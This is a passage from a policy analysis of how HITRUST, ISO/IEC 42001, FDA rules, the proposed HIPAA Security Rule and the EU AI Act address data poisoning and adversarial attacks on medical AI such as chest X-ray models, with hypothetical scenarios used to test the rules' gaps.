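The main alternative is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it requires an organisation to set up a management system and keep improving it, but it covers AI in general, including ethics and transparency. BARR Advisory's *ISO 42001 vs. HITRUST’s AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the HITRUST assessment as more targeted and prescriptive on security. BARR has an interest in companies pursuing such certificates, but the requirements support its comparison. A HITRUST assessor looks for a check on training data in every data-driven system, while an ISO/IEC 42001 audit depends largely on the risks and controls the organisation has identified for itself.

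HITRUST puts the difference more strongly: "Governance shows intent; HITRUST proves AI systems are secure in practice." That is an overstatement for evasion and poisoning, because a vendor can meet the requirement to evaluate defences even if its model fails under every attack. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a robustness threshold either, but it is open to organisations that only use AI. The hospital that subscribes to a scribe cannot get HITRUST's AI certificate, but it could seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001 for how it selects and supervises the product.

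## FDA expectations of makers of AI-enabled medical devices

HITRUST and ISO certificates are voluntary, but a company that sells medical devices in the United States must meet FDA requirements. Software that looks for disease in chest X-rays counts as a device. The FDA usually reviews such software before sale, so it can ask about a model's defences before any hospital relies on them.

### What the manufacturer does and what the hospital does

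FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) describes security as a responsibility that manufacturers share with hospitals, clinicians and patients. The manufacturer designs the safeguards, tests them and supplies updates. The hospital connects the device to its network, configures it and manages it under its own security framework, such as CSF 2.0.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers assume an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay the data on it. For an X-ray model, this means assuming that someone may change an image on its way from the scanner. Manufacturers may leave some risks for the hospital to manage, but only after assessing them and explaining them to the hospital. A device whose labelling lacks adequate security information may be "misbranded", which violates the law.

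### Section 524B

FDA guidance only recommends, but section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is binding. Congress added it in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software that the manufacturer has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The manufacturer of a cyber device must:

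- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and release updates and patches
- provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components

Failing to meet the second duty is a prohibited act under the same law. According to Blue Goat Cyber, a company that sells security services to device makers, the FDA can put an application on hold at its first technical screening if information required by section 524B is missing.

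Section 524B does not mention AI. Whether it covers a poisoned model depends on what "secure" means for a device whose software is intact but whose training data were false. The FDA appears to read the section broadly, since it offers its draft advice on poisoning and evasion to help manufacturers meet its requirements.

### The general cybersecurity guidance

The current version of the general guidance dates from 3 February 2026. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes this version as a minor revision to match a new rule on quality management. The guidance covers devices that contain AI and devices with no network connection.

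The FDA says that past data cannot show how likely a cyber incident is, so it recommends that manufacturers assess exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a weakness. A manufacturer therefore cannot dismiss data poisoning just because there are no confirmed cases. This approach avoids a problem with the Health Sector Coordinating Council's threat model template, in which hospitals rate the likelihood of attacks that nobody has recorded.

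The FDA also wants diagrams and explanations of the device's architecture from several angles. One of these "views" covers attacks that could harm many patients at once. The FDA's example is a network of bedside monitors that all restart together. A poisoned model belongs in this view too, because every hospital that installs it gets the same flaw.

Other parts of the guidance suit ordinary software better than AI models. The bill of materials covers software components, their support status and their known vulnerabilities, but a manufacturer could complete it without naming any sources of training data. The FDA also recommends tracking the share of known vulnerabilities that manufacturers patch and how long patching takes. Neither figure is much use for vulnerability to adversarial inputs, because no patch fully fixes it.

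### The draft guidance on AI

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (draft, January 2025) deals with these attacks directly and gives seven examples of AI risks that cyber threats can affect. The X-ray examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the FDA.

| Risk | What an attacker might do | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Inject false or maliciously altered data | A technician labels pneumonia films as normal. |
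| Model inversion or stealing | Use forged or altered data to infer details of a model or copy it | A competitor submits thousands of films and trains a copy on the answers. |
| Model evasion | Craft inputs that the model misclassifies | Someone changes a few pixels to hide a collapsed lung. |
| Data leakage | Gain access to sensitive training or input data | An intruder downloads the training films. |
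| Overfitting | Make a model fit its training data too closely, so that it copes badly with modified patient data | The model learns one hospital's image borders instead of signs of disease. |
| Model bias | Introduce or worsen bias, or plant a backdoor that triggers it | The model misses tumours in one group of patients. |
| Performance drift | Shift the input data gradually | Someone adjusts the scanner's contrast a little each week. |

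The categories overlap. The FDA lists backdoors under bias, although a backdoor can affect any patient whose image contains the trigger. Like NIST's draft profile, the FDA's list includes drift among the things an attacker can cause, so a manufacturer that sees drift has reason to consider sabotage. The FDA doesn't list prompt injection, but it presents the list as incomplete.

For poisoning and evasion, an application should include a threat model and a risk assessment that cover whatever is specific to AI. It should describe the controls and explain why the security tests suit the model's risks. At least one architecture view should show how an attack on the AI component could affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

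The FDA suggests controls but doesn't require any particular one. Against poisoning, it mentions validating, authenticating and cleaning data, looking for anomalies, checking hashes, and adversarial training. Against evasion, it mentions adversarial training and strict checks that inputs fit the expected pattern. Manufacturers should also report how they handled any loss of accuracy from adversarial training, which would give reviewers figures to question.

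Some of the FDA's suggestions are weak. It lists adversarial training under poisoning, although this mainly helps against evasion. For forged data that cause bias or overfitting, it mentions watermarking, which can prove who owns a model but does not keep false data out. It also mentions secure multi-party computation, which lets hospitals train a model together without showing one another their data. Like secure aggregation, this can hide poisoning.

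The FDA expects, at minimum, evidence from penetration testing and fuzz testing. In fuzz testing, testers feed malformed input to software to see whether it fails, which might reveal that a damaged image file crashes the device. Fuzz testing is a poor test for evasion because an adversarial X-ray is a valid file.

Adding random noise to valid images would not be much better. In the weighted-sum model described earlier, changing every pixel of a 224 by 224 image by one grey level in the worst direction shifts the score by about 197 times the average absolute weight. If the directions are random and the weights are equal in size, the typical shift is

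$$\frac{\sqrt{224 \times 224}}{255} \approx 0.9$$

times that weight. A model could pass thousands of random tests and still fail against the first attacker who computes a gradient. The FDA sets no minimum accuracy under attack, but a reviewer could reasonably ask how fuzzing addresses evasion, since the manufacturer has to justify its choice of tests.

The FDA recommends that the public summary of an authorised device describe the size and source of its training data and how the manufacturer will update the model. The recommended contents do not include the results of security tests, so hospitals may never see them unless they request them as part of their own vendor checks.

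### Still a draft

In July 2026, the FDA's page for the AI guidance was still labeled "Draft" and "Not for implementation". The final version had been on the FDA's B-list for fiscal 2026, a list of documents to publish if resources permit. On 1 October 2026, the agency moved it to its top priorities for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

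Some manufacturers may hope for changes to the FDA's draft guidance. McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*, reported that two major trade associations considered it at least partly redundant with existing guidance. They are right about the general cybersecurity process, because the older guidance already included threat models and penetration tests, but that guidance lacks the draft's lists of AI risks and controls.

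### AAMI CR515

Manufacturers can also consult *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (CR515, 2025), a report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes technical standards for medical devices. The report covers threats from data collection through to maintenance. It is 26 pages long and costs US$189.

CR515 is a "consensus report", which is shorter than a full standard. AAMI's AI committee chose this form because the threats were developing quickly (AAMI, 2026). The report supplements SW96, an existing AAMI standard for managing security risks, so a manufacturer can add the AI threats to a process it already uses.

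Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* counts 15 types of threat in CR515. These include poisoning, evasion, and attacks on a model's output. For example, an attacker might change the model's answer from "suspicious" to "normal" before the radiologist sees it, without touching the X-ray or the model. Authenticating the message between the model and the radiologist's screen would help against that attack, but adversarial training would not.

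The FDA added CR515 to its list of recognised consensus standards, effective 19 February 2026. Manufacturers can cite a recognised standard in an application and declare that they conform to it, but they don't have to use it. Arnett, writing in the trade magazine *24x7*, notes that hospitals can now ask about CR515 when they buy or maintain devices. If a manufacturer said it followed CR515, that would show it had considered the right threats, but the hospital would still need the test results.

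### What reviewers ask

Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device companies, reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about the security of AI devices, including data poisoning and control of data. Some of the questions were about products with only a USB port, or products for which the FDA had not previously asked for security documents.

This is one firm's experience, but if it is typical, the draft's ideas are already affecting reviews. Hogan Lovells does not say how many applications or questions it is describing. Its clients may have unusually difficult cases, and the firm benefits if companies think they need legal help. The questions about USB devices are at least consistent with the general guidance, which is not limited to networked products.

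### An X-ray device from threat model to update

Suppose a company wants to sell a model that moves suspicious chest X-rays up a radiologist's queue. The company starts with a pretrained network and trains it on 200,000 X-rays from five hospitals.

The company's threat model should identify who can add or label films at each hospital, who trained the original network, who can alter a film on its way to the model, and who can send out an update. The first is the hardest to identify because the company cannot see the hospitals' audit logs, but it could require each hospital to supply a record of who labelled every film.

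The company then chooses controls, which could include authenticating films in transit, hashing the training set, having independent radiologists reread a sample from each hospital, and adversarial training. It could also add to the FDA's minimum test evidence the two measurements that HITRUST does not require: the model's accuracy under a stated attack such as PGD, and the share of deliberately mislabelled films that the company's data checks find.

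After authorisation, the company wants to retrain the model every six months on films from its customers. It could apply to the FDA for each change that needs a new review, or include a predetermined change control plan in its first application. Ropes & Gray (2024) describe the modifications in such a plan as pre-authorised, so the company can make them later without a new application. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, the procedure for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new application.

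Poisoned data can enter a model through retraining. Suppose the plan lets the company release an update if sensitivity on 500 known cancers falls by no more than two percentage points, or ten cancers. At one customer, a technician has been labelling early cancers in one group of patients as normal. The model retrained on those labels misses eight cancers that the old one found, all in that group. Sensitivity falls by 1.6 points, so the update passes. Because the company has followed its plan, it can send the update to every customer without another FDA review.

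The test would be even weaker if the company drew its 500 cancers from the new films, because the cancers the technician had labelled as normal would be missing. A better plan would use a test set that customers cannot change, set a separate limit for each patient group, and require someone to examine every cancer that only the new model misses. The company could also release the update to a few hospitals first, though a short trial might not reveal a pattern of missed cancers that emerges slowly.

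Blue Goat Cyber argues that each retraining should prompt a review of the threat model as well as of performance. The company would profit from extra reviews, but the advice is sensible here because the original threat model covered five hospitals, and by the second year the films might come from 80.

A change control plan lets the FDA examine the retraining procedure in advance and ask for checks on new labels, so it does not necessarily make poisoning easier. Without a plan, the company would have to decide whether each change needed a new application, and the FDA might never see smaller changes.

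Monitoring after release may not reveal the problem either. The FDA suggests watching for changes in patients, input data and user behaviour, and for corrupted data such as missing values and duplicate records. The technician's films have none of these faults. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which is for devices similar to an existing one. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but they can report a missed cancer only if someone connects it to the device. The company can then use its update system to restore the previous model, provided it kept a copy.

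### Software outside the FDA's reach

Many AI products never go through this process. US law excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
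4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently.

The X-ray model fails the first criterion, so it remains a device under the FDA's revised guidance of 6 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. Software that reads a patient's notes and suggests treatments could meet all four criteria.

The revision relaxed the FDA's approach to the third criterion. Software that gives a single recommendation may still count as a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), the agency also removed its discussion of decisions made under time pressure and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily. Both matter for security because a hurried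 doctor who trusts the software is less likely to notice a bad recommendation caused by data poisoning.

The law firm Arnold & Porter, in Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software*, finds no explicit change in the FDA's approach to AI. But it expects more AI decision support to reach doctors without FDA review, mainly because of the new policy on wearable devices.

An AI scribe that only drafts notes is probably not a device, because it is meant for documentation, not diagnosis or treatment. If it starts to suggest diagnoses, its maker has to consider the four criteria. The status of hospital-built models is less settled. The FDA conducts premarket review when someone applies to market a device, and a hospital that trains a model for its own patients usually does not apply. Its model may analyse the same X-rays as a commercial product without the FDA seeing a threat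 model.

Poisoned data can reach a regulated device through unregulated software. In the fake-patient scenario of Abtahi and colleagues, an AI scribe accurately records invented symptoms. If a manufacturer later trains a cardiac triage device on those notes, the FDA can ask how the manufacturer checked them, but it has no comparable review of the scribe. The manufacturer's threat model would need to cover the clinic visits where the notes were recorded.

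Devices built on large generative models raise a similar problem, since the manufacturer may not control the underlying model. The FDA published a discussion paper on these devices on 18 August 2026. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the discussion paper raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's version. Monitoring both could help a manufacturer notice when a supplier's update changes its device's behaviour. The discussion paper sets no expectations for manufacturers, but draft guidance on generative AI is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027.

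## The proposed revision of the HIPAA Security Rule

FDA review probably doesn't cover an AI scribe that only drafts notes, and it rarely covers a model that a hospital builds for its own patients. The HIPAA Security Rule applies to the hospital in both cases because both systems handle patient data. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) proposes the first changes to that rule since 2013 and was still pending in late November 2026.

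### What the present rule covers

Four of the rule's current requirements could apply to AI. A hospital must analyse the risks to its electronic PHI, protect that information from improper alteration, record and review activity in its systems, and obtain written assurances from its business associates. HHS confirms that electronic PHI remains protected when it is part of training data or a prediction model.

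The rule covers privacy attacks on AI fairly well. If an outsider could reconstruct patients' faces from a hospital's model, that risk would belong in the hospital's risk analysis. The rule covers manipulation of models less well, because it protects identifiable information and not the behaviour of models that learn from it.

Suppose a technician wants a chest X-ray model to miss pneumonia. If she changes diagnoses in patients' records, she alters electronic PHI, and the hospital's duty to protect that data's integrity arguably applies. She could produce the same model by changing the labels in a training folder to which the hospital has copied the films without names, dates or record numbers. Those copies may no longer be individually identifiable, in which case the rule does not protect them.

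Evasion raises a similar problem. Editing the pixels of a stored retinal photograph alters PHI, but sticking a patch on the camera lens does not, because the patch is already in the original image. If the model then classifies the eye as healthy, it adds a false statement to the record through an authorised process without changing any existing information.

Activity records could show who entered false labels, but searching many charts for a pattern raises the privacy problems that Abtahi and colleagues describe. Business associate agreements cover what a vendor does with the hospital's patient data, so they may not help if the vendor trained its model on poisoned public images before it had any hospital customers.

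### What HHS proposed

The proposal consists of regulatory text, which would become binding if HHS finalised it, and a long preamble that explains the text. HHS does not mention AI in the regulatory text. It discusses AI mainly in a part of the preamble where it asks the public for information about new technologies.

| Subject | Proposed duty | Remarks on AI in the preamble |
|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | List all technology assets that may affect electronic PHI, with their version, location and the person accountable; update the list at least yearly and after relevant changes | HHS would expect the list to include AI software that handles electronic PHI or learns from it. |
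| Risk analysis | Assess in writing all reasonably anticipated threats, their likelihood and their impact | The analysis must consider how much electronic PHI an AI tool accesses, and who receives the data and the output. |
| Patching | Install available patches within 15 days for critical risks and 30 days for high risks | Rapid responses to vulnerabilities will be necessary as AI becomes more common. |

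Neither the regulatory text nor the preamble's section on AI names data poisoning or adversarial inputs. The threats HHS describes there are phishing with generative AI, malicious code that adapts to its surroundings, and AI tools that reveal personal information from their training data. The first two use AI to attack ordinary systems, and the third is a privacy problem. HHS did ask whether any technologies could cause harm that the rule could not address without changes, which gave commenters a chance to raise poisoning.

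Lawyers have interpreted the proposal differently. McGuireWoods, a law firm, says that HHS could have set new rules for AI but chose to ask for more input. JD Supra's *AI Meets HIPAA Security* treats the AI inventory as a requirement. Both readings are defensible. The regulatory text defines technology assets to include software and data, so hospitals would have to list AI systems even though the text does not mention them. But it has no comparable wording that would require hospitals to check their training labels.

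### Applying the proposed duties to a poisoned model

The proposal's most promising change for AI is its wider scope. The inventory would include assets that hold no PHI but could affect it. HHS gives the example of an internet-connected heating and ventilation control through which an intruder could reach patient data. A de-identified training set might also qualify if the resulting model writes in patients' charts. But HHS would keep the current definition of integrity, so a hospital could argue that a false new entry does not violate integrity because it does not alter existing data. HHS could settle the question with a sentence in the final rule.

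Hospitals would also have to complete a written evaluation before making changes such as software updates. This would be a natural time to compare a retrained X-ray model with the old one, film by film. However, the evaluation would only have to determine whether the change may affect electronic PHI, so a hospital could complete it without testing the model's accuracy.

The patching duty fits AI poorly. Hospitals would have to follow authoritative lists of known vulnerabilities, such as NIST's National Vulnerability Database, but these would not include a backdoor in a hospital's own fine-tuned model. The exception for cases where no patch exists, as with adversarial inputs, may be more useful for AI. HHS would require the hospital to document that there is no patch and adopt "compensating controls". For the X-ray model, that could mean having a radiologist read every film.

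The deadlines could even do harm. If a vendor offered a retrained model as the fix for a critical risk, the hospital would have 15 days to install it, unless the update would adversely affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of electronic PHI. It is unclear whether a loss of diagnostic accuracy would count, so a hospital that suspected the new model was worse might have to choose between meeting the deadline and testing the model properly.

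The proposed rule would require backups to be no more than 48 hours older than the live data. This helps against ransomware, but a false label would reach the backup within two days, and the rule's proposed backup provisions don't specify how long to keep older copies. Hospitals would also need yearly written verification that their business associates had deployed the required technical safeguards. These include encryption, access controls and penetration testing, but not checks on the content of training data.

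HHS also proposed broadening the definition of malicious software, which currently covers software designed to damage or disrupt a system. The new definition would cover software intended to perform any unauthorised action that harms a system or electronic PHI, which could include a model with a deliberate backdoor. The hospital would then have to protect its systems against such models, though malware scanners are unlikely to find them.

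### Costs, objections and replies

HHS estimated that the changes would cost about US$9 billion in the first year and US$6 billion in each of the next four. It calculated that they would pay for themselves if they reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7 to 16 per cent. That calculation does not include the benefit of preventing model poisoning, which may occur without a breach. It also omits the cost of the inventory, because HHS considers an inventory part of the risk analysis that organisations are already required to do.

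HHS received 4,700 comments on the proposal, according to TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates*. In December 2025, more than 100 hospital systems, provider organisations and industry associations urged HHS to withdraw it, citing its cost and deadlines they considered unreasonable. The law firm Alston & Bird calls the proposal a "radical shift" from a flexible rule to a more rigid one and notes that organisations would have only 240 days after publication to comply. The proposal would abolish "addressable" specifications, which let organisations adopt a documented alternative, and would allow only specific exceptions.

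In the proposal, HHS replies that most of the obligations would not change substantially and that the new wording mainly clarifies them. It points out, for example, that most software now has encryption built in. It also says that organisations would still have some choice of security measures.

Paula Stannard directs the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the part of HHS that enforces HIPAA. At a health technology conference in early 2026, she defended the proposal's principles as good practice and said that there was "a very high cost of doing nothing", mentioning ransom payments, repairs, lawsuits and penalties. TechTarget also reports that she said the Trump administration might take a different view of the burdens and benefits, and that OCR had not decided which changes to finalise.

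Stannard's argument supports spending on security, but it does not show that these duties are worth US$9 billion in their first year. Her critics could accept that attacks are expensive and still want more time or more choice of safeguards. The reported dispute is about ordinary cybersecurity, so it offers little evidence of whether either side would support a duty specific to data poisoning.

### Status in late 2026

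HHS's official page on the proposal, *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*, confirms that the current rule remains in effect during the rulemaking. According to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*, the federal government's 2026 regulatory agenda lists the proposal as a "long-term action". The previous agenda had projected final action for May 2026. If HHS published a final rule in July 2027 and kept the proposed timetable, organisations would have to comply by late February or March 2028.

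HHS published a final HIPAA rule on 19 November 2026, but it concerns privacy and patients' access to their records. National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* notes that some people have called it a "security" update, although it leaves the Security Rule unchanged.

The new privacy rule requires changes to business associate agreements, though some existing agreements do not need to be updated until January 2028. National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* suggests that organisations might be able to update their agreements for both rules at once. Hospitals could also use those negotiations to require notice of suspected data poisoning, without waiting for HHS to act.

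### Naming the attacks or relying on risk analysis

The strongest argument for a general duty is that it can cover new threats without new rulemaking. HHS designed the Security Rule to be technology-neutral for this reason. If HHS meets its July 2027 date, the current revision will have taken about two and a half years from proposal to final rule. A list of AI attacks written in 2013, when HHS last changed the rule, would not have included prompt injection. The current definition of malicious software shows how examples can age, since its only example is a virus. A general duty also spares organizations that don't use AI, such as a dental practice without it, from reading about attacks on AI models.

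HHS's experience with inventories is the strongest argument for naming the attacks. In 2003, HHS did not explicitly require an inventory because it thought organisations would understand that a risk analysis needs one. After nearly 20 years of enforcement, it says that organisations "routinely disregard" this step. In its 2016 and 2017 audits, only 14 per cent of 166 health plans, providers and clearinghouses were substantially meeting their duty to analyse risks. An organisation that has not listed its servers is unlikely to think of data poisoning without being prompted. The EU names such attacks in its AI Act.

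The audit results can also support the argument against a new duty. Hospitals that struggle with basic risk analysis may respond with more paperwork, or take staff away from defending against ransomware, a far better documented threat.

If a poisoned model missed cancers and OCR investigated under the general duty, OCR would ask for the hospital's risk analysis and have to argue that poisoning was a reasonably anticipated threat to electronic PHI. The hospital could reply that nobody has confirmed such an attack on a clinical model in use. OCR could cite warnings from NIST, the FDA and the Health Sector Coordinating Council and would have a reasonable case, but the hospital might not learn what the law required until after patients had been harmed.

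A specific duty to check training data would be easier to enforce, because OCR could ask for records of the checks. But a hospital might satisfy it with a token effort. In *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS*, a federal appeals court held that the duty to have a mechanism for encrypting PHI did not specify how effective the mechanism must be. HHS wants to close this gap by defining "implement" to require that a safeguard "function as expected".

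That definition works well for encryption, since an investigator can test whether a laptop's disk is encrypted. No comparable standard exists for checking labels. A specific duty to check them would need a measurable standard, such as the share of planted false labels that the check finds.

OCR would also have to learn of the problem. Many of its investigations follow breach reports, and a poisoned model that discloses no records may never prompt such a report. Audits are an alternative, but HHS estimates that the rule covers 822,600 health care establishments, not counting most business associates, so a round of 166 audits would reach about one in 5,000.

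HHS could combine the two approaches by keeping the general duty and requiring organisations that use AI to consider manipulated training data and inputs in their risk analysis. It could present these as examples, as it does with viruses and worms in its new definition of malicious software, so the duty would still cover attacks nobody has thought of yet. This would cost little compared with the rest of the proposal. A hospital could still rate the risk as low but would have to give written reasons that OCR could examine.

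## The EU AI Act's requirement on poisoning and adversarial examples

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes most medical devices with AI. Article 15 names data poisoning and adversarial examples, which HHS left out of its proposed HIPAA text. Device makers do not have to comply with Article 15 until August 2028, and European standards bodies are still working on a way to judge compliance.

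### The fifth paragraph of Article 15

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The fifth paragraph, on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their ...". Their technical protections must also include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

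In the EU AI Act, "model poisoning" means manipulating pretrained components used in training. NIST and HITRUST each use the term differently, so a hospital comparing a vendor's EU documents with its HITRUST certificate could easily be confused.

"Where appropriate" qualifies the list of measures but not the duty to be resilient. The maker of a drug-dose calculator that follows fixed rules can ignore data poisoning, because the calculator has no training data. The maker of an X-ray model might argue that adversarial training is inappropriate because it lowers accuracy and a radiologist reads every film. The law firm Lewis Silkin supports such arguments by seeing "some element of proportionality" in the paragraph. But the maker would still have to show that the model is resilient without adversarial training. HITRUST only asks the maker to consider extra measures and carry out those it judges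 necessary.

It is unclear whether the phrase "unauthorised third parties" covers insiders. A technician who mislabels films probably counts if an outside company trains the model on them, because she doesn't work for that company and nobody authorised her to enter false labels. The argument is harder if the hospital trains the model itself, because she is its employee. But the list of attacks is not expressly limited to third parties, so measures against poisoning arguably have to cover her in both cases.

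The Act's rules on data quality avoid this problem. Training data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible", and a false label is an error regardless of who entered it or why. Article 15(4) also requires makers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This could happen with a sepsis alert that retrains on nurses' responses to its own warnings.

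### Prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control

The fifth paragraph of Article 15 calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" the attacks, but the article does not define these verbs. The draft standard *prEN 18282*, from CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations, defines some of them. To "detect" is to identify an attack or an attempted one. To "control" is to limit, contain or manage the consequences over time, which is narrower than the usual meaning of "control" in security frameworks. The examples in the table are illustrations for an X-ray model.

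| Verb | Data poisoning | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Restrict who can label films, and sign each batch | Authenticate films on their way to the model, and train it on perturbed films |
| Detect | Compare each hospital's label counts over time, and reread a sample of films | Investigate films on which the model and the radiologist clearly disagree |
| Respond | Stop retraining and warn the hospitals that use the model | Withdraw the model's answer and find out where the film came from |
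| Resolve | Remove the false labels and retrain, or restore an earlier model | Close the route the attacker used |
| Control | Release each update to a few hospitals first | Have a radiologist read every film, whatever the model reports |

A manufacturer that only hashed its training set would have a measure to prevent and detect poisoning, but none to respond to, resolve or control for it. The Act's requirement is therefore more demanding than a general duty to keep data secure, especially for attacks by authorised people, which preventive measures often fail to stop.

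### Which medical AI is high-risk

In June 2025, two EU groups of national representatives, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the Artificial Intelligence Board, endorsed joint guidance on how the AI Act fits with medical device law. The European Commission hosts the guidance, *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), but it is not legally binding and does not represent the Commission's official position.

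According to MDCG (2025), medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. A notified body is an independent organisation that checks products against EU requirements before sale. The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes from I (lowest risk) to III (highest). Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III need a notified body's assessment, as do a few in class I, such as sterile ones.

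The commercial X-ray triage model would almost certainly qualify as high-risk. An AI scribe that only drafts notes probably would not, if it is not a device. MDCG also lists "in-house" devices, which hospitals make for their own use under an exemption, as not high-risk by this route. A hospital that trains its own X-ray model under that exemption would therefore not be bound by Article 15, although its technicians could poison the model as easily as a commercial one. The hospital could still follow the draft standard, which CEN and CENELEC say can also apply to systems that are not high-risk.

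MDCG observes that device law covers the risks of medical software but does "not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems". The AI Act adds requirements for those risks. The security-related requirements MDCG mentions include continuous risk management that covers robustness, procedures to ensure data integrity, and automatic logs of the system's operation. A manufacturer can include all of this in its existing device documentation, as long as it meets both sets of requirements.

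### The provider and the hospital

Under the AI Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. For the X-ray model, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. MDCG warns against equating "deployer" with the device-law term "user", which means the person who uses the device, such as the radiologist.

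Article 15 is mainly the provider's responsibility, because it concerns the system's design and development. Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and report risks to the provider. The hospital must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Abtahi and colleagues expect poisoning to go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months or longer, so a hospital that deletes its logs after six months could comply with the Act and still destroy the evidence of an attack.

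A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take over the duties in Article 15. Fine-tuning an X-ray model on local films might count as such a modification, depending on how much it changes the model. Under amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original provider must generally give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This would help the hospital find out how the original model behaves under attack.

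Providers also need written agreements with the suppliers of models and other components, specifying what information and access the suppliers will give them. But this rule exempts free and open-source components, except general-purpose AI models. A company that builds its X-ray model on an open-source image classifier from a public repository may therefore have no supplier to ask about backdoors.

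The same regulation allows providers and hospitals to process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could help a hospital investigate why a model misses cancers in one group of patients, which might be a sign of poisoning. The permission does not cover security monitoring in general. Providers and hospitals must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias, so a hospital that suspected an attack would need another legal basis to keep the data as evidence.

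### Assessment by a notified body

The X-ray company goes through a single assessment for both device law and the AI Act, following the procedure in the Medical Device Regulation. In that assessment, the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15. It also examines the company's quality management system for AI.

Notified bodies that already assess medical devices may take on this work if their existing notification shows that they meet certain requirements, including some on competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Some will probably need to hire specialists, because someone who can judge a device's clinical evidence may never have tested an image classifier against PGD attacks.

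### The law in late 2026

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities.

A company that lawfully sells at least one unit of its X-ray model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, which could affect public hospitals if they count as public authorities.

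It is unclear whether retraining on new films would count as a significant change in design. If it does, each retrained model would come under Article 15, but companies might put off useful updates to avoid the extra work. If it doesn't, a company could keep adding new, possibly poisoned data to an exempt model for years.

The law could change again before 2028. In December 2025, the Commission proposed revising the device regulations, in COM(2025) 1023. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this would make device law the main framework and limit how far the AI Act applies to devices. During the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament similarly proposed moving devices to the part of the Act's Annex I where most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly. The final Omnibus moved only machinery. It did not enact the Commission's December proposal, which was still pending when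 Taylor Wessing wrote after the political agreement of May 2026.

The Omnibus does include narrower relief. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify cases in which it will limit AI Act requirements because product law already gives equal or better protection. Device law doesn't explicitly cover risks specific to AI, so it would be hard to justify using this relief to remove the duty on poisoning and adversarial examples.

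### The draft cybersecurity standard

Companies often comply with EU product law by following a harmonised standard. Once the European Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities.

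CEN and CENELEC submitted prEN 18282, the draft standard for Article 15(5), for comment in May 2026. The German standards body DIN (2026) accepted comments until 15 July. The planned publication date is 12 January 2027, but publication alone will not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission replied to the European Ombudsman that it first reviews each standard and cites only those it assesses positively.

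To save time, CEN and CENELEC have decided that AI standards can skip the formal vote if the first round of comments has a positive outcome. The committee would then address the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the cybersecurity standard takes this route, a weakness reported in July 2026 could remain in the first edition.

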